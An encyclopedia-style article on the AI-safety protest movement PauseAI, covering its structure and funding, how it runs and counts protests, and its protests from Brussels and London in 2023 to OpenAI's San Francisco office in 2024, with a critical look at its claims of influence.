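# PauseAI's protests from 2023 to 2025: turnout, press coverage and claimed results

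## What PauseAI is and how its protests are organised and counted

PauseAI is a volunteer movement that asks governments to halt the training of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems until developers can make them safely. Joep Meindertsma, the head of a Dutch software firm, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023. According to PauseAI's *About Us* page, he put his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the existential risks of AI, meaning the danger that systems more capable than people escape human control and cause human extinction. The movement held its first public action, a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, within the month.

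*Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that PauseAI's name comes from an open letter. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the letter in March 2023. It called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

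Unlike the letter, which asked laboratories to pause for a set period, PauseAI asks governments for a pause that lasts until a condition is met. Its current demand, published in its September 2025 newsletter, *A new phase for PauseAI*, is that governments sign a treaty halting "the training of the most powerful general AI systems" until people know how to make such systems safe and keep them under democratic control. An earlier version called the pause "temporary", but PauseAI dropped the word because some readers took it as a forecast that the condition would soon be met. The demand covers only the training of new frontier systems, so existing chatbots would keep running.

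In PauseAI's mid-2026 funding appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes describe the pause as a means of preventing catastrophe and say they would support a better one if it emerged. They say the demand is blunt because a movement cannot rally behind a carefully hedged list of policy options.

### Volunteers, chapters and money

Most of PauseAI's activity began on Discord, a chat platform where anyone with the link can join a group's server. In an undated roadmap, PauseAI reported more than 2,000 server members and more than 100 active volunteers. The September 2025 newsletter reported "over 600 members". These figures measure different things, and the largest includes people who joined the server and did nothing else.

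National chapters grew out of the server. Volunteers in the same country would meet there, start weekly calls, and in time run their own protests and write to their own politicians. PauseAI had 15 chapters by late 2025, according to its newsletter *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*. Some chapters became legal entities before PauseAI itself did. PauseAI lists PauseAI UK as a company from December 2023 and PauseAI US as a Californian nonprofit from January 2024, and dates its own Dutch foundation to February 2024.

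Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training, founded and runs PauseAI US, which has its own staff and fundraising. PauseAI's website has listed her among the leaders of national chapters, but da Rui and Fournes describe PauseAI US as a distinct entity with a different leadership and approach. The two organisations broke publicly in September 2026, when Fournes, by then PauseAI's chief executive, emailed supporters that PauseAI "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". He objected to attacks on people's character, which he called incompatible with PauseAI's commitment to nonviolence. Elmore holds that working for the AI companies or defending them is wrong, and that there is no polite way to tell people so. Readers debated the message on the forum LessWrong under the heading *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, where several commenters who disliked her tone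 still found it absurd to class criticism of character with violence. During the protests of 2023 to 2025, all of which came before the break, the two organisations appeared in public under what looked like one name.

For its first two and a half years PauseAI had a loose leadership of around twenty people, with a different subset at each meeting. Since December 2025 it has had a small paid executive team under Fournes, who previously built up the French chapter. The team reports to a board that Meindertsma chairs. The organisation calls itself a federation. Each chapter adopts a common mission statement, a code of conduct and shared guidance on messaging, and otherwise decides for itself what to do. The central team holds the rights to the name and can withdraw a chapter's licence to use it. Almost all the protests from 2023 to 2025 therefore predate the paid team, and volunteers organised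 them with little central control.

Da Rui and Fournes put PauseAI's whole budget from 2023 to mid-2026 at under $600,000, or roughly $200,000 a year at most. In a reply to a reader of the appeal, PauseAI put the Future of Life Institute's 2024 spending at $17 million. The institute is also PauseAI's largest single funder, Goldman reported. Its 2025 grant allowed PauseAI to advertise four paid posts; before that, nearly everyone worked unpaid. By the time of the roadmap, PauseAI had also given volunteers more than €40,000 in microgrants for their own projects.

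PauseAI's paid team costs more than its previous arrangement. Da Rui and Fournes said the organisation needed at least $300,000 a year to keep its executives and hold PauseCon, its training conference for volunteers, twice a year. They warned that the money would run out in October 2026. PauseAI then reported in the comments that a significant donation should extend its funding by about two months, to December 2026, and that volunteers would take over again if the money ran out. Fournes was still writing to supporters as chief executive in September. It is unclear whether PauseAI has since raised enough to keep its staff.

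Not all the chapters depend on that money. A volunteer in Australia wrote under the appeal that the Australian chapter would continue without it. PauseAI UK, however, had relied on the central organisation for all its costs, which Miller, its director, put at around £100,000 a year. The central organisation could keep paying them only until the end of June 2026. In its own appeal for core funding, PauseAI UK reported that it had about three months of money left at minimal spending.

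### Putting on a protest

Anyone can organise a PauseAI protest, and PauseAI publishes a step-by-step guide for people who have never done it. PauseAI opens the guide by saying that even a protest "with only one participant" can have a big impact, especially if the media take notice. A good part of the guide is about the press, because coverage lets a lone protester reach a newspaper's readers as well as passers-by.

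The organiser first picks a place that fits the message, such as a company's headquarters, a parliament or a ministry, and if possible a date when something relevant is happening there. The AI summits were obvious choices for PauseAI, which wants a treaty, because governments that could sign one met there to discuss the risks and uses of advanced AI with each other and with the companies that build it. The summits took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024 and in Paris in February 2025.

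The organiser next chooses a specific request, such as asking a named politician to support a pause, and writes a press release around it. PauseAI advises sending the release to journalists one or two days before the protest and offering interviews there. The organiser also sets up an event page, usually on Facebook or the event invitation site Luma, and posts about the protest two weeks before and again the day before. Handing out flyers works best exactly a week before the protest, at the same place and time, because people with weekly routines will pass by again. Signs should have large letters, few words and PauseAI's orange, and no swearing, since newspapers often won't print it. PauseAI refunds printing costs, and organisers who want a large prop can apply for a microgrant. The guide includes going for drinks afterwards as part of the job, because a protest is also a way to build a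 community.

PauseAI also advises protesters to stand close together for photographs, and editors to crop the pictures tightly, so that the scene feels more crowded. This is ordinary publicity practice, but it makes PauseAI's own pictures poor evidence of turnout.

The guide says that protests "can and often will" shift public opinion, votes, corporate behaviour and policy, and that only violent ones backfire. But findings about mass demonstrations may not apply to a protest of a dozen people.

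Because the invitation is so open, it is not always clear which protests count as PauseAI's. An early list by PauseAI has 15 entries between May 2023 and February 2024, two of them marked "not officially PauseAI". It also includes protests in London and San Francisco that began a few days before the Brussels protest, which PauseAI elsewhere calls its first.

PauseAI has a strict code of conduct for protesters, who pledge to avoid physical and verbal aggression, to provoke nobody, and to treat police and bystanders with respect. PauseAI opposes violence on moral grounds and also because it considers violence the quickest way to undermine its message. In a description of its culture, PauseAI adds that members must be "extra careful to not look crazy" because outsiders often dismiss its concerns as crazy. PauseAI also rules out breaking the law, even peacefully.

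That last rule separates PauseAI from Stop AI, a San Francisco Bay Area group that the press and the public often confuse with it. Stop AI wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at nearly any mental task, and it practises civil disobedience. Police have arrested some of its members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded it in 2024 after a period in PauseAI, which had listed Reichstadter as the head of one of its volunteer teams. Elmore told Goldman that she "kicked them out" because they wanted to break the law. Stop AI has since removed both men, and it too says it is nonviolent.

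PauseAI rejects illegal and violent tactics but is more accepting of other drastic ones. When Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside the AI company Anthropic in September 2025, and two other men did the same at Google DeepMind in London, PauseAI told its readers that it was not behind the strikes but had "a huge amount of respect" for people willing to do such things.

PauseAI's open Discord server makes any such line hard to enforce. In April 2026 someone tried to firebomb the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the suspect had posted on the server. PauseAI found 34 messages from him over two years, none explicitly calling for violence, and said he had never been a member. Both groups condemned the attack. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher critical of both, told Goldman that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young followers even when nobody advocates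 violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against grouping those who seek a pause or regulation with those who want to destroy technology by force.

### Counting the crowd

Turnout matters more to PauseAI than the line about a single participant suggests. Da Rui and Fournes describe protests as a way to show how many people care about AI risk and how serious they are. They draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that movements get political leaders' attention through a mix of worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. A lone protester can show commitment, but showing numbers requires a crowd and someone to count it.

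A reporter's count is an estimate made by a journalist at the event. Its main strength is that the reporter usually has no stake in the size of the crowd. But reporters round, and the error can be proportionally large when the crowd is small. Reporting 16 people as "about 20", for example, overstates turnout by a quarter. Reporters may also stay for only half an hour of a three-hour event, or repeat an organiser's figure without attributing it.

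An organiser's count comes from people who were there throughout and often know the participants by name. When protests take place in several cities on one day, only the organisers can add them all up. But they also want the total to be large. PauseAI and its partners claimed a record before the international protest of 21 October 2023 had taken place, advertising it under the title *Tomorrow, the largest AI safety protest ever*. Organisers' accounts of what a crowd thought can also be disputed. PauseAI reported in an appeal that, at an assembly after a London march in February 2026, people who had come out of concern for AI's present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". Someone who attended replied under the appeal that there had been no convergence, and that the organising groups had agreed on the demand before the march began. Nobody in that exchange challenged PauseAI's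 figure of 300 marchers, but the dispute is a reason to read organisers' accounts with some care.

The sign-up count is the number of people who registered on an event page. It measures intentions rather than turnout, but it is tempting to quote because it is exact, public and available in advance. Some people register and stay at home, while others hear about the protest from a friend and come without registering. The London protest of October 2023 had both a sign-up form and a Facebook event, so anyone who added the two together could have counted the same person twice.

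A reporter's count is preferable when one exists, followed by an organiser's count. A sign-up count is a last resort, useful mainly as a sign of interest. There is often less choice for coordinated protests, because a journalist can confirm turnout in one city at most and the worldwide total has to come from the organisers.

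## The first protests, from Brussels to Bletchley Park, May to November 2023

### Brussels

On Tuesday, 23 May 2023, five people protested outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels against an AI event the company was hosting. The count comes from Volpicelli's (2023) Politico report, *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels*, which called the protest "puny". One of the five carried a placard that read "10 percent extinction risk is not acceptable". Another placard, according to Nik Samoylov's *Update from Campaign for AI Safety*, read "Build AI safely or don't build AI at all". Samoylov ran the Campaign for AI Safety, a small group that bought billboards, organised petitions for a moratorium on AI and publicised PauseAI's protests throughout 2023.

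The 10% figure came from a survey. PauseAI (2023) said in its press release that half of AI researchers saw a chance of 10% or more that superhuman AI would mean the end of humanity. It asked readers whether they would board a plane if half the engineers thought it that likely to crash. Alistair Stewart, a master's student organising protests in London that week, told a reporter that 48% of the experts saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or other grave threats. He seems to have been describing the same finding more carefully, since PauseAI's somewhat starker version mentioned only the end of humanity.

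PauseAI wanted governments, and the EU in particular, to hold a summit on the risks of AI. It argued that a company that paused on its own would fall behind its rivals, so governments would have to impose the pause. A country that paused alone would have much the same problem, so governments would need to meet and agree on a pause together. PauseAI chose Microsoft as the target because the company had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and was racing Google and Anthropic to build the most powerful systems.

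Microsoft told Politico that it was "optimistic" about AI and that everyone who builds or uses the technology had "a collective obligation to do so responsibly". The part of the statement that Volpicelli quoted did not mention a pause or a summit. Meindertsma had also arranged to meet a European Commission official that day, but the meeting did not go ahead as planned.

Most PauseAI members worked in technology or had a background in AI safety, Meindertsma told Volpicelli. The protesters in Brussels fitted that description. Ruben Dieleman worked for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch foundation concerned with threats that could wipe out humanity, and another protester said he studied robotics but would not give his name. The group's Discord server had about 140 members at the time.

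The protest got a lot of press for five people on a street corner, partly because of its timing. Google's chief executive was in Brussels that week to talk to legislators about AI, and Sam Altman was touring Europe to meet heads of government, so Politico's readers were already thinking about the subject. Three weeks later, in *Could AI lead us to extinction?*, Khatsenkova (2023) introduced PauseAI to Euronews's audience as an international collective lobbying the EU. By the end of June, Meaker (2023) had interviewed Meindertsma for Wired about his fears and those of his followers, in *Meet the AI protest group campaigning against human extinction*. Both headlines mention extinction but not PauseAI's request for a summit, which was harder to put across than its fear.

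### London, a few days earlier

PauseAI counts the Brussels protest as its first, but it is third on the list that PauseAI kept, after a protest at Google DeepMind in London from 19 to 22 May and a picket at OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May.

The London protest certainly carried PauseAI's name. Stewart's plan, which PauseAI published beforehand, set out four sessions. Protesters would spend two hours outside DeepMind's offices in King's Cross on the Friday and three hours there on the Monday evening. On the Saturday and Sunday they would hand out material and look for recruits outside Effective Altruism Global, a conference for people trying to work out how to do the most good. Stewart hoped for up to 30 people at what he called "this first protest" and thought it might become a weekly event.

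Foot (2023), in *Watch out! The robots are coming*, a report for the Camden New Journal, described two protesters, Stewart and Joseph Miller. Miller was a 23-year-old research engineer who later became the director of PauseAI UK. The two men had a two-person banner and a table with academic papers and chocolate brownies. Foot described only one session, and others may have drawn more people. Both men stressed that they were not targeting DeepMind exclusively. Miller compared AI with climate change, which had also "started with experts raising concerns". Foot could not get a comment from DeepMind and quoted its website, where the company promised to act as "responsible pioneers".

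Foot gave no date for the protest, but Kahn (2023), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman credits Elon Musk with teaching him the importance*, wrote in Fortune on Wednesday, 24 May, that protesters from "a group calling itself Pause AI" had begun picketing DeepMind earlier that week. That leaves Monday, when Stewart had planned his last session, or Tuesday, the day of the Brussels protest. Volpicelli also wrote that PauseAI had already protested in London and San Francisco. London therefore very probably came before Brussels, by four days if the Friday session went ahead as planned.

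PauseAI may start its history in Brussels because that protest was closest to its founder. In its first weeks, people in other cities could use the PauseAI name, and Stewart used it loosely. On 24 May he helped organise a protest at University College London (UCL), where Altman was giving a talk. He told Kahn that his group was not affiliated with PauseAI, though it shared many of the same goals. PauseAI lists the UCL protest as not officially its own. By October a local paper was calling Stewart one of PauseAI's founders in Britain.

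Official or not, the UCL protest was about the size of the one in Brussels. Kahn saw "a half-dozen young men" with signs next to the queue for a 985-seat auditorium. The queue went up several flights of stairs and most of the way down the block. In a report for The Verge, *Sam Altman sells superintelligent sunshine as protestors call for AGI pause*, Vincent (2023) described "a handful of protesters". One used a megaphone to accuse Altman of having a Messiah complex. Another, the Oxford student Gideon Futerman, told Vincent he hoped Altman was "selling a grift", because otherwise OpenAI really could build what it promised. Stewart asked for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 until researchers had solved alignment, the problem of making a future superintelligent system act in ways that don't harm people.

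After the talk, admirers crowded around Altman for selfies and business advice. The protesters kept chanting outside, but Kahn noticed that they stopped to talk thoughtfully with curious audience members.

On 3 June PauseAI held a candlelit vigil at sunset outside the United Nations headquarters in New York. It called the vigil one "of hope" and asked governments to organise a summit, largely repeating the wording of the Brussels press release. It did not report turnout.

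### The British summit

Four days after the vigil, the British government announced that it would host the first AI Safety Summit in the autumn. PauseAI, which had been asking for a summit, dated the announcement to 7 June in a press release later that month.

PauseAI later wrote in *Towards the next AI Safety Summit (Seoul 2024)* that its primary goal had been to convince one government to organise a summit, and that Britain had announced one "just 5 weeks after the first PauseAI protest". It did not say that the protests caused the announcement, but a reader could easily infer that they did.

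The five-week interval is wrong. The announcement came 15 days after the Brussels protest and 19 days after the first planned session at DeepMind. Five weeks before the announcement was 3 May, more than two weeks earlier than anything on PauseAI's own list. The true interval makes it less likely that the protests had any influence, though it might look more impressive because it is shorter. A government needs time to decide on an international summit, and two or three weeks is little time for a new group to start protesting, get noticed and change a prime minister's plans.

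Before 7 June, PauseAI and its allies had protested outside DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and the United Nations, and outside a talk by Altman. They first protested outside the British Parliament, in Parliament Square, on 8 June, the day after the announcement. No reporter who covered the May protests mentioned a British official taking an interest in them.

In April, before PauseAI's first protest, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act urged President Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to convene a summit, Betz (2023) reported for Fox News. In their open letter, quoted in The Next Web's *EU lawmakers fear AI moving too fast call for global oversight*, they described progress in AI as "faster and more unpredictable" than expected.

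The heads of the AI companies had much better access to the British government than PauseAI did. Altman went straight from the UCL talk to dinner with the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Altman had recently co-written a blog post calling for an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to police the most advanced AI. The same week, Foot reported that Sunak had set up an AI taskforce and was promising regulatory "guard rails".

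On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including the top executives of three leading AI companies, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). The summit announcement followed eight days later.

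Samoylov was an ally of PauseAI, but he did not credit the protests for Sunak's promise to look into the existential risk from AI. He congratulated the Center for AI Safety and the AI researcher David Krueger "on this achievement", and covered the Brussels protest separately, further down in the same update. His congratulations concerned Sunak's promise, not the summit itself, but they show that he thought the prime minister was listening to the Center and Krueger.

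The timing is therefore the only evidence that the protests played a part, and it is weak. PauseAI asked for a summit in a month when lawmakers, scientists and company heads were all pressing governments to act on the same risk. The summit would probably have happened without the Brussels protest.

### From Parliament Square to The Hague

Once the government had promised a summit, PauseAI needed a new demand. It began calling for a pause before the summit and for the summit's agenda to include a pause.

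Little is recorded about the protest in Parliament Square on 8 June beyond its entry on PauseAI's list. More is known about Melbourne, where Altman spoke at the convention centre on 16 June. The protesters planned to meet his audience on the way in and again on the way out. PauseAI asked the Australian government to take the lead on pausing and to press for a pause at the British summit. Samoylov (2023), in *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety*, named Michael Huang as the organiser and put the turnout at "several activists". No source gives a more precise figure for any PauseAI protest between the vigil in New York and the end of August.

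On 29 June PauseAI gathered in Westminster outside the Office for AI, the government unit responsible for AI policy. Sunak had just introduced a £100 million AI safety taskforce, led by the technology investor Ian Hogarth, and had tweeted that it would "Dramatically speed up UK AI capability". PauseAI pointed out that Hogarth had written a Financial Times article titled "We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI", and asked Sunak to take the same position.

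The protesters wanted Britain to pause on its own, as a precedent for other countries. In Brussels five weeks earlier, in May, PauseAI had argued that national pauses were difficult because no country wanted to go first. The two positions are compatible, since one country must go first if others are to follow, but PauseAI did not explain why Britain should be willing to do so. The Campaign for AI Safety confirmed that activists had gathered that day but gave no number.

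PauseAI's July protest, at the Foreign Office in London, was aimed at the United Nations Security Council. Britain held the Council's presidency that month, and the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, was to chair the Council's first formal meeting on AI on 18 July. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists the scheduled speakers as the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

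PauseAI protested outside the Foreign Office for an hour on 13 July and for another hour on 18 July, while the UN Security Council was meeting in New York. It asked the Council to impose a global pause on the largest training runs, the long computations in which developers build a new model. PauseAI argued that the Council was one of the very few bodies that could produce the treaty it wanted. This was a very large demand to make of a first discussion, in a body where any of five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a resolution. PauseAI also criticised the British ambassador, Barbara Woodward, for saying that AI "is not itself an actor". It thought this showed a lack of technical expertise, because the danger it feared was that an AI system would act on its own. PauseAI reported on the second protest the same day ("We're not letting up in London!") but gave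 no turnout.

The Dutch protest followed on 11 August, a month later than first advertised. The Campaign for AI Safety announced it as a one-hour protest on a Friday afternoon at Wijnhaven in The Hague. The group reported that activists gave speeches, handed out flyers, talked to residents and called on the Dutch government to prioritise reducing the risks of AI.

Neither PauseAI nor the Campaign for AI Safety gave a turnout for New York, The Hague, or any of the London protests in June and July. Organisers tend to publish numbers they are proud of, so the crowds were probably small. The press also covered these protests less than the ones in Brussels and at UCL. In its list of media coverage, PauseAI named Politico and Euronews for the Brussels protest but did not connect any article with New York, Melbourne or The Hague.

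### Seven cities on one day

PauseAI's first coordinated protest took place on Saturday, 21 October 2023, eleven days before the summit. In September, the Campaign for AI Safety (2023) had advertised protests in San Francisco, London, Jerusalem, Brussels and The Hague, and at places still to be named in Italy and Germany. Holly Elmore announced the final list the day before the protest, in *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*. It included only San Francisco, London and The Hague from the original plan, and added Boston, Melbourne, Ottawa and Copenhagen, for a total of seven locations in six countries. Another group, Align the World, organised the Ottawa protest.

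Elmore's announcement asked policymakers to ban companies from building a superintelligence, with rules that apply before a company starts training a model, because the spread of a capability is hard to control once it exists. It asked companies to say openly that they would support a pause in principle, even if competition kept them from stopping on their own. It also asked the people invited to the summit to put safety before economic growth.

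Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, had already responded to the main request, saying that "pausing AI development now would be premature" and that he did not expect the summit to produce "hard controls". PauseAI quoted both remarks in its press release for 21 October. Meindertsma said in the same release that he was glad Britain was showing leadership on AI safety, "but we're not seeing the level of urgency that it deserves".

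Stewart was a little more hopeful. Foot (2023), in *New Pause AI demand for moratorium*, interviewed him the day before the London protest, which the campaigners were calling their "biggest protest yet". Stewart said his worries had grown over the summer, but that the British government seemed to be taking the matter seriously compared with others. "Our job as protesters is to be saying we are not doing enough," he added. As at UCL in May, he talked about lost jobs, disinformation and surveillance before extinction, whereas PauseAI's press releases began with extinction.

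The Campaign for AI Safety (2023) reported afterwards that "voices around the world" had united, but it did not say how many. The only figure is for San Francisco, where a participant estimated that 30 to 40 people turned up. The participant was not an organiser and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. By the same account, the participant already knew about four in five of the protesters from the Bay Area's rationality, effective altruism and AI safety communities, and PauseAI had not yet started a protest movement beyond them. Passers-by were fairly friendly. Perhaps one group in four took a flyer, some drivers honked in support, and 2,000 to 3,000 people may have seen the protest in its two hours.

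The seven-city protest was probably the largest AI safety protest up to then, as advertised, though the earlier ones had been small. Reporters in May had counted two people at DeepMind, five in Brussels and about six at UCL. San Francisco alone drew more people than those three protests combined.

The people who went to the San Francisco protest disagreed about whether it had been worth it. An organiser put the cost at around $2,000, excluding her own salary, and thought that cheap. One participant objected that the protesters had borne most of the cost themselves. Valuing each person's time at $100 or more an hour, this participant put the total above $10,000, and had found the protest more tiring than an ordinary hour of work. Another, who had gone in their free time, called it "kind of a fun adventure" and would have paid to be there. Nobody had a way to measure what the protest had changed.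 The participant who estimated the turnout guessed that most of its value lay in the chance that it would grow into something much larger.

Public opinion looked more promising than the turnout. A British poll by YouGov and Control AI, another campaign group, found that 60% of respondents supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans. But a petition to the same effect had only 48 signatures, according to the Campaign for AI Safety's update celebrating the protests.

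### Outside the fence at Bletchley Park

PauseAI protested at Bletchley Park on Wednesday, 1 November, when the summit opened there. It demanded "an immediate and indefinite pause" on frontier AI research and development, which was stronger than the "temporary" pause it asked for elsewhere. Its press release also called on the delegates to immediately ban the creation of superintelligent AI, and it reused Meindertsma's October statement about the lack of urgency. To show how little time might be left, PauseAI cited the forecasting site Metaculus, where the predicted date for the first artificial general intelligence had moved from 2047 to 2026 in 18 months.

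The delegates are unlikely to have seen much of the protest. Rowley (2023), who reported from Bletchley for the Islington Tribune in *What happens in Bletchley, stays in…*, could not get close enough "to see the grass". It was raining, and high metal fences and road blocks surrounded the park. Rowley noted "tens of police" on bicycles, on horseback and on foot. Neither Rowley nor PauseAI gave a number for the protesters, whose placard read "Don't race if you don't know how to steer".

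One of the protesters, Kabir Kumar, told Rowley about his eight-year-old sister. "I would like her to live to become an adult," he said, and he did not think the world was on track for that. He expected any intelligence greater than ours to take the resources people need to survive, or not to care whether it left them a habitable planet. He suggested it might cause something like a nuclear winter to cool its servers. He doubted the summit would do enough to prevent this. A local man walking past told Rowley that there was already no work in Bletchley, only nail bars and takeaways, and that he reckoned AI was going to take over.

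PauseAI reported that New Scientist had also covered the protest. Sunak told the press that it was "important not to be alarmist".

All 28 countries at the summit signed its main result, the Bletchley Declaration. According to the encyclopedia article *AI Safety Summit 2023*, the declaration focused on "identifying AI safety risks of shared concern" and on policies that each country would build in response. The signatories, who included the United States, China and Britain, also acknowledged problems of control, meaning that an advanced system might not do what people intended, which was the danger PauseAI's members had protested about in May. But the declaration did not require anyone to stop training AI systems.

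PauseAI called it "an important first step, yet it is far from enough", and repeated that it wanted a binding treaty. It had little reason to expect one from this meeting, since Clifford had ruled out hard controls weeks before. PauseAI had argued since its Brussels protest that governments would have to meet before they could agree on a pause. They had now met and agreed to meet again, in Seoul and then in Paris.

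## Protests at company offices in San Francisco, 2023 to 2025

PauseAI's volunteers in Europe mostly aimed their protests at governments. In San Francisco, the obvious targets were AI companies, beginning with OpenAI. PauseAI called a picket outside OpenAI's headquarters there for 20 May 2023, three days before the protest in Brussels.

The picket was planned to run for three days, starting at one o'clock on a Saturday, so most of it would have fallen on a weekend. PauseAI's announcement, *San Francisco's 3-Day Picket* (2023), called it "the first protest in history to address AI safety", although Stewart had planned to be outside DeepMind in London the day before. The organisers chose OpenAI because GPT-4 had put it in the lead, and because it had recently let outside developers connect plugins to its models, a step they thought had drastically sped up AI development. They said they had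 "a lot of respect" for OpenAI's people and thought the company was in the perfect position to support a pause. They also wanted an international summit, which OpenAI could not call.

The picket did go ahead, according to Politico, but how many people came, and whether anyone stayed for three days, is unknown.

### Meta and its model weights

The next protest in the city, on Friday, 29 September 2023, had a much narrower complaint. Holly Elmore led it outside Meta's office on Howard Street to oppose the company's practice of publishing the weights of its AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model on their own machines.

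OpenAI and Google kept their models on their own servers, where they could filter users' requests and the models' responses. Meta had released the weights of its Llama 2 model, including a version with no safety training. In a press release published by the trade site insideHPC as *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), Elmore called this "irreversible proliferation", because a company cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them. She wanted Meta to stop releasing weights and governments to require proof that AI systems are safe before release, as they do for medicines and aircraft.

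PauseAI lists the protest as "not officially PauseAI". The press release described the protesters only as "concerned citizens", and PauseAI US was not yet a legal entity. Three weeks later Elmore was announcing the October coordinated protest under PauseAI's name, so the distinction probably had more to do with paperwork than with who attended.

Elmore (2023), *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, called for protesters on the Effective Altruism Forum ten days before the event and described Meta's models as "fundamentally unsafe". Readers criticized the post. Richard Ngo replied that existing models were nowhere near as dangerous as the ones most AI safety researchers worried about. He argued that if campaigners called current models unsafe and nothing terrible happened, people would hold it against them when they later warned about something worse.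 Tyler Johnston, who had worked in animal advocacy, thought this asked too much of a protest. He thought the public would hear only that Meta's AI work was bad, which in his experience was enough to put pressure on a company, and that precision could wait until laws were being drafted.

Elmore did accept Ngo's second objection, which was to her accusation that Meta was passing off Llama as open source when its licence did not qualify. Steven Byrnes pointed out that if Meta agreed and made its models properly open, the protesters would have to come back the next week and say that this was even worse. Elmore removed the point as too confusing.

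She had timed the protest for four o'clock so that the protesters could talk to employees on their way home. One reader asked whether any AI researchers worked in that building, and suggested that the protesters practice conversations with Meta staff and try to get at least one of them to come for drinks. Byrnes was less hopeful. When a group once protested outside a firm where he worked, management emailed everyone to suggest using the side door, and he did.

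The narrow demand attracted people whom a call for a pause might have put off. Matthew Barnett said he would go even though he was "vaguely against trying to stop AI development right now", because he thought publishing the weights of ever more capable models would eventually help terrorists. Another reader who planned to attend had considered how it might hurt their career, but thought they were less likely than most people in similar positions to get a job at an AI company anyway. Others may well have decided differently, since many people in the city who are concerned about AI safety work for AI companies or might like to. One reader thought Elmore was targeting the wrong company, because Meta dismissed the risks but lagged behind three rivals that talked about safety and raced ahead regardless.

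The technical press covered the protest. IEEE Spectrum's *Protesters Decry Meta’s “Irreversible Proliferation” of AI* contrasted the protesters' complaint with the view that openness is the only way to make AI trustworthy, and DailyAI reported a banner reading "Don't open source doomsday". It is unclear how many people came or whether Meta responded.

### OpenAI and the Pentagon, February 2024

On 10 January 2024 OpenAI rewrote its usage policies. The old version had prohibited both "weapons development" and "military and warfare". Under the new version, users still could not "develop or use weapons", but the explicit ban on military use was gone. The Intercept (2024) first reported the change two days later, in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*. In its changelog, OpenAI said only that it had made the policies "clearer" and added "service-specific guidance",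 according to Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*.

OpenAI told Engadget that it was already working on cybersecurity with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It was also talking to the Pentagon about preventing suicide among veterans. In a statement that Verdict quoted, OpenAI said it had been unclear whether the old ban on "military" use allowed such beneficial projects, and that it had changed the policy "to provide clarity".

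By then Elmore was already planning a protest at OpenAI. The day after the protest, she wrote in *Holly Elmore's Shortform* that she had conceived it about a month and a half ahead as a general protest against the company. When the news about the Pentagon came out, she made reversing the policy change the "small ask", a specific, topical request that gives journalists a reason to write. The "big ask" was, as always, a pause, which she thought was all most onlookers would take in.

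The protest took place outside OpenAI's headquarters on Monday, 12 February, from 4:30 to 6 p.m. On its event page, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *PauseAI / No AGI Protest @ OpenAI San Francisco*, PauseAI told OpenAI to end its relationship with the Pentagon and take no military clients. The organisers argued that nobody could trust a company that changed its ethical limits whenever they became inconvenient. They also quoted Sam Altman, who had said that people should hit the brakes if models were improving in ways they didn't fully understand. In another interview, he had called predicting the models' abilities a "fun guessing game". PauseAI concluded from the two remarks that it was time to brake. The page also advertised a protest in Britain that day, at a location still to be decided, but PauseAI's list of past protests includes only the San Francisco protest for that date.

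PauseAI US did most of the organising, in partnership with No AGI, a group run by Sam Kirchner, who later co-founded Stop AI. Both groups wanted OpenAI to stop working with the military and to be regulated from outside, but they disagreed about whether AGI should ever be built. In VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI*, Elmore said her group wanted "a global, indefinite pause on frontier development of AGI until it's safe". Kirchner did not want anyone to build AGI even if it was safe. He said that if machines did everything for everyone, people would lose the meaning they get from work, which he called "the psychological threat". He preferred research into whole brain emulation, which means running a copy of a human brain on a computer.

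A proof that AGI was safe would satisfy PauseAI US but not Kirchner. Both opposed OpenAI's work with the Pentagon, which Elmore also used to argue that AI companies cannot regulate themselves. She told VentureBeat that Altman had boasted in June 2023 that OpenAI's board could fire him, but that in November it turned out that it couldn't. Now OpenAI had loosened its usage policy too. She asked what such policies were for if they did not stop OpenAI from doing anything it wanted.

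VentureBeat reported "dozens" of protesters, who pleaded with OpenAI's engineers leaving work to quit their jobs. The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office* also gave "dozens", but it used a picture of a different protest and may have taken the number from VentureBeat. Elmore called the event a success but did not say how many people came. The best figure is therefore one reporter's loose count, which is consistent with a crowd about the size of the one in San Francisco the previous October.

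VentureBeat quoted the two organisers but nobody from OpenAI. There are no reports of an engineer resigning because of what the protesters said, though an engineer who did might not have told the protesters.

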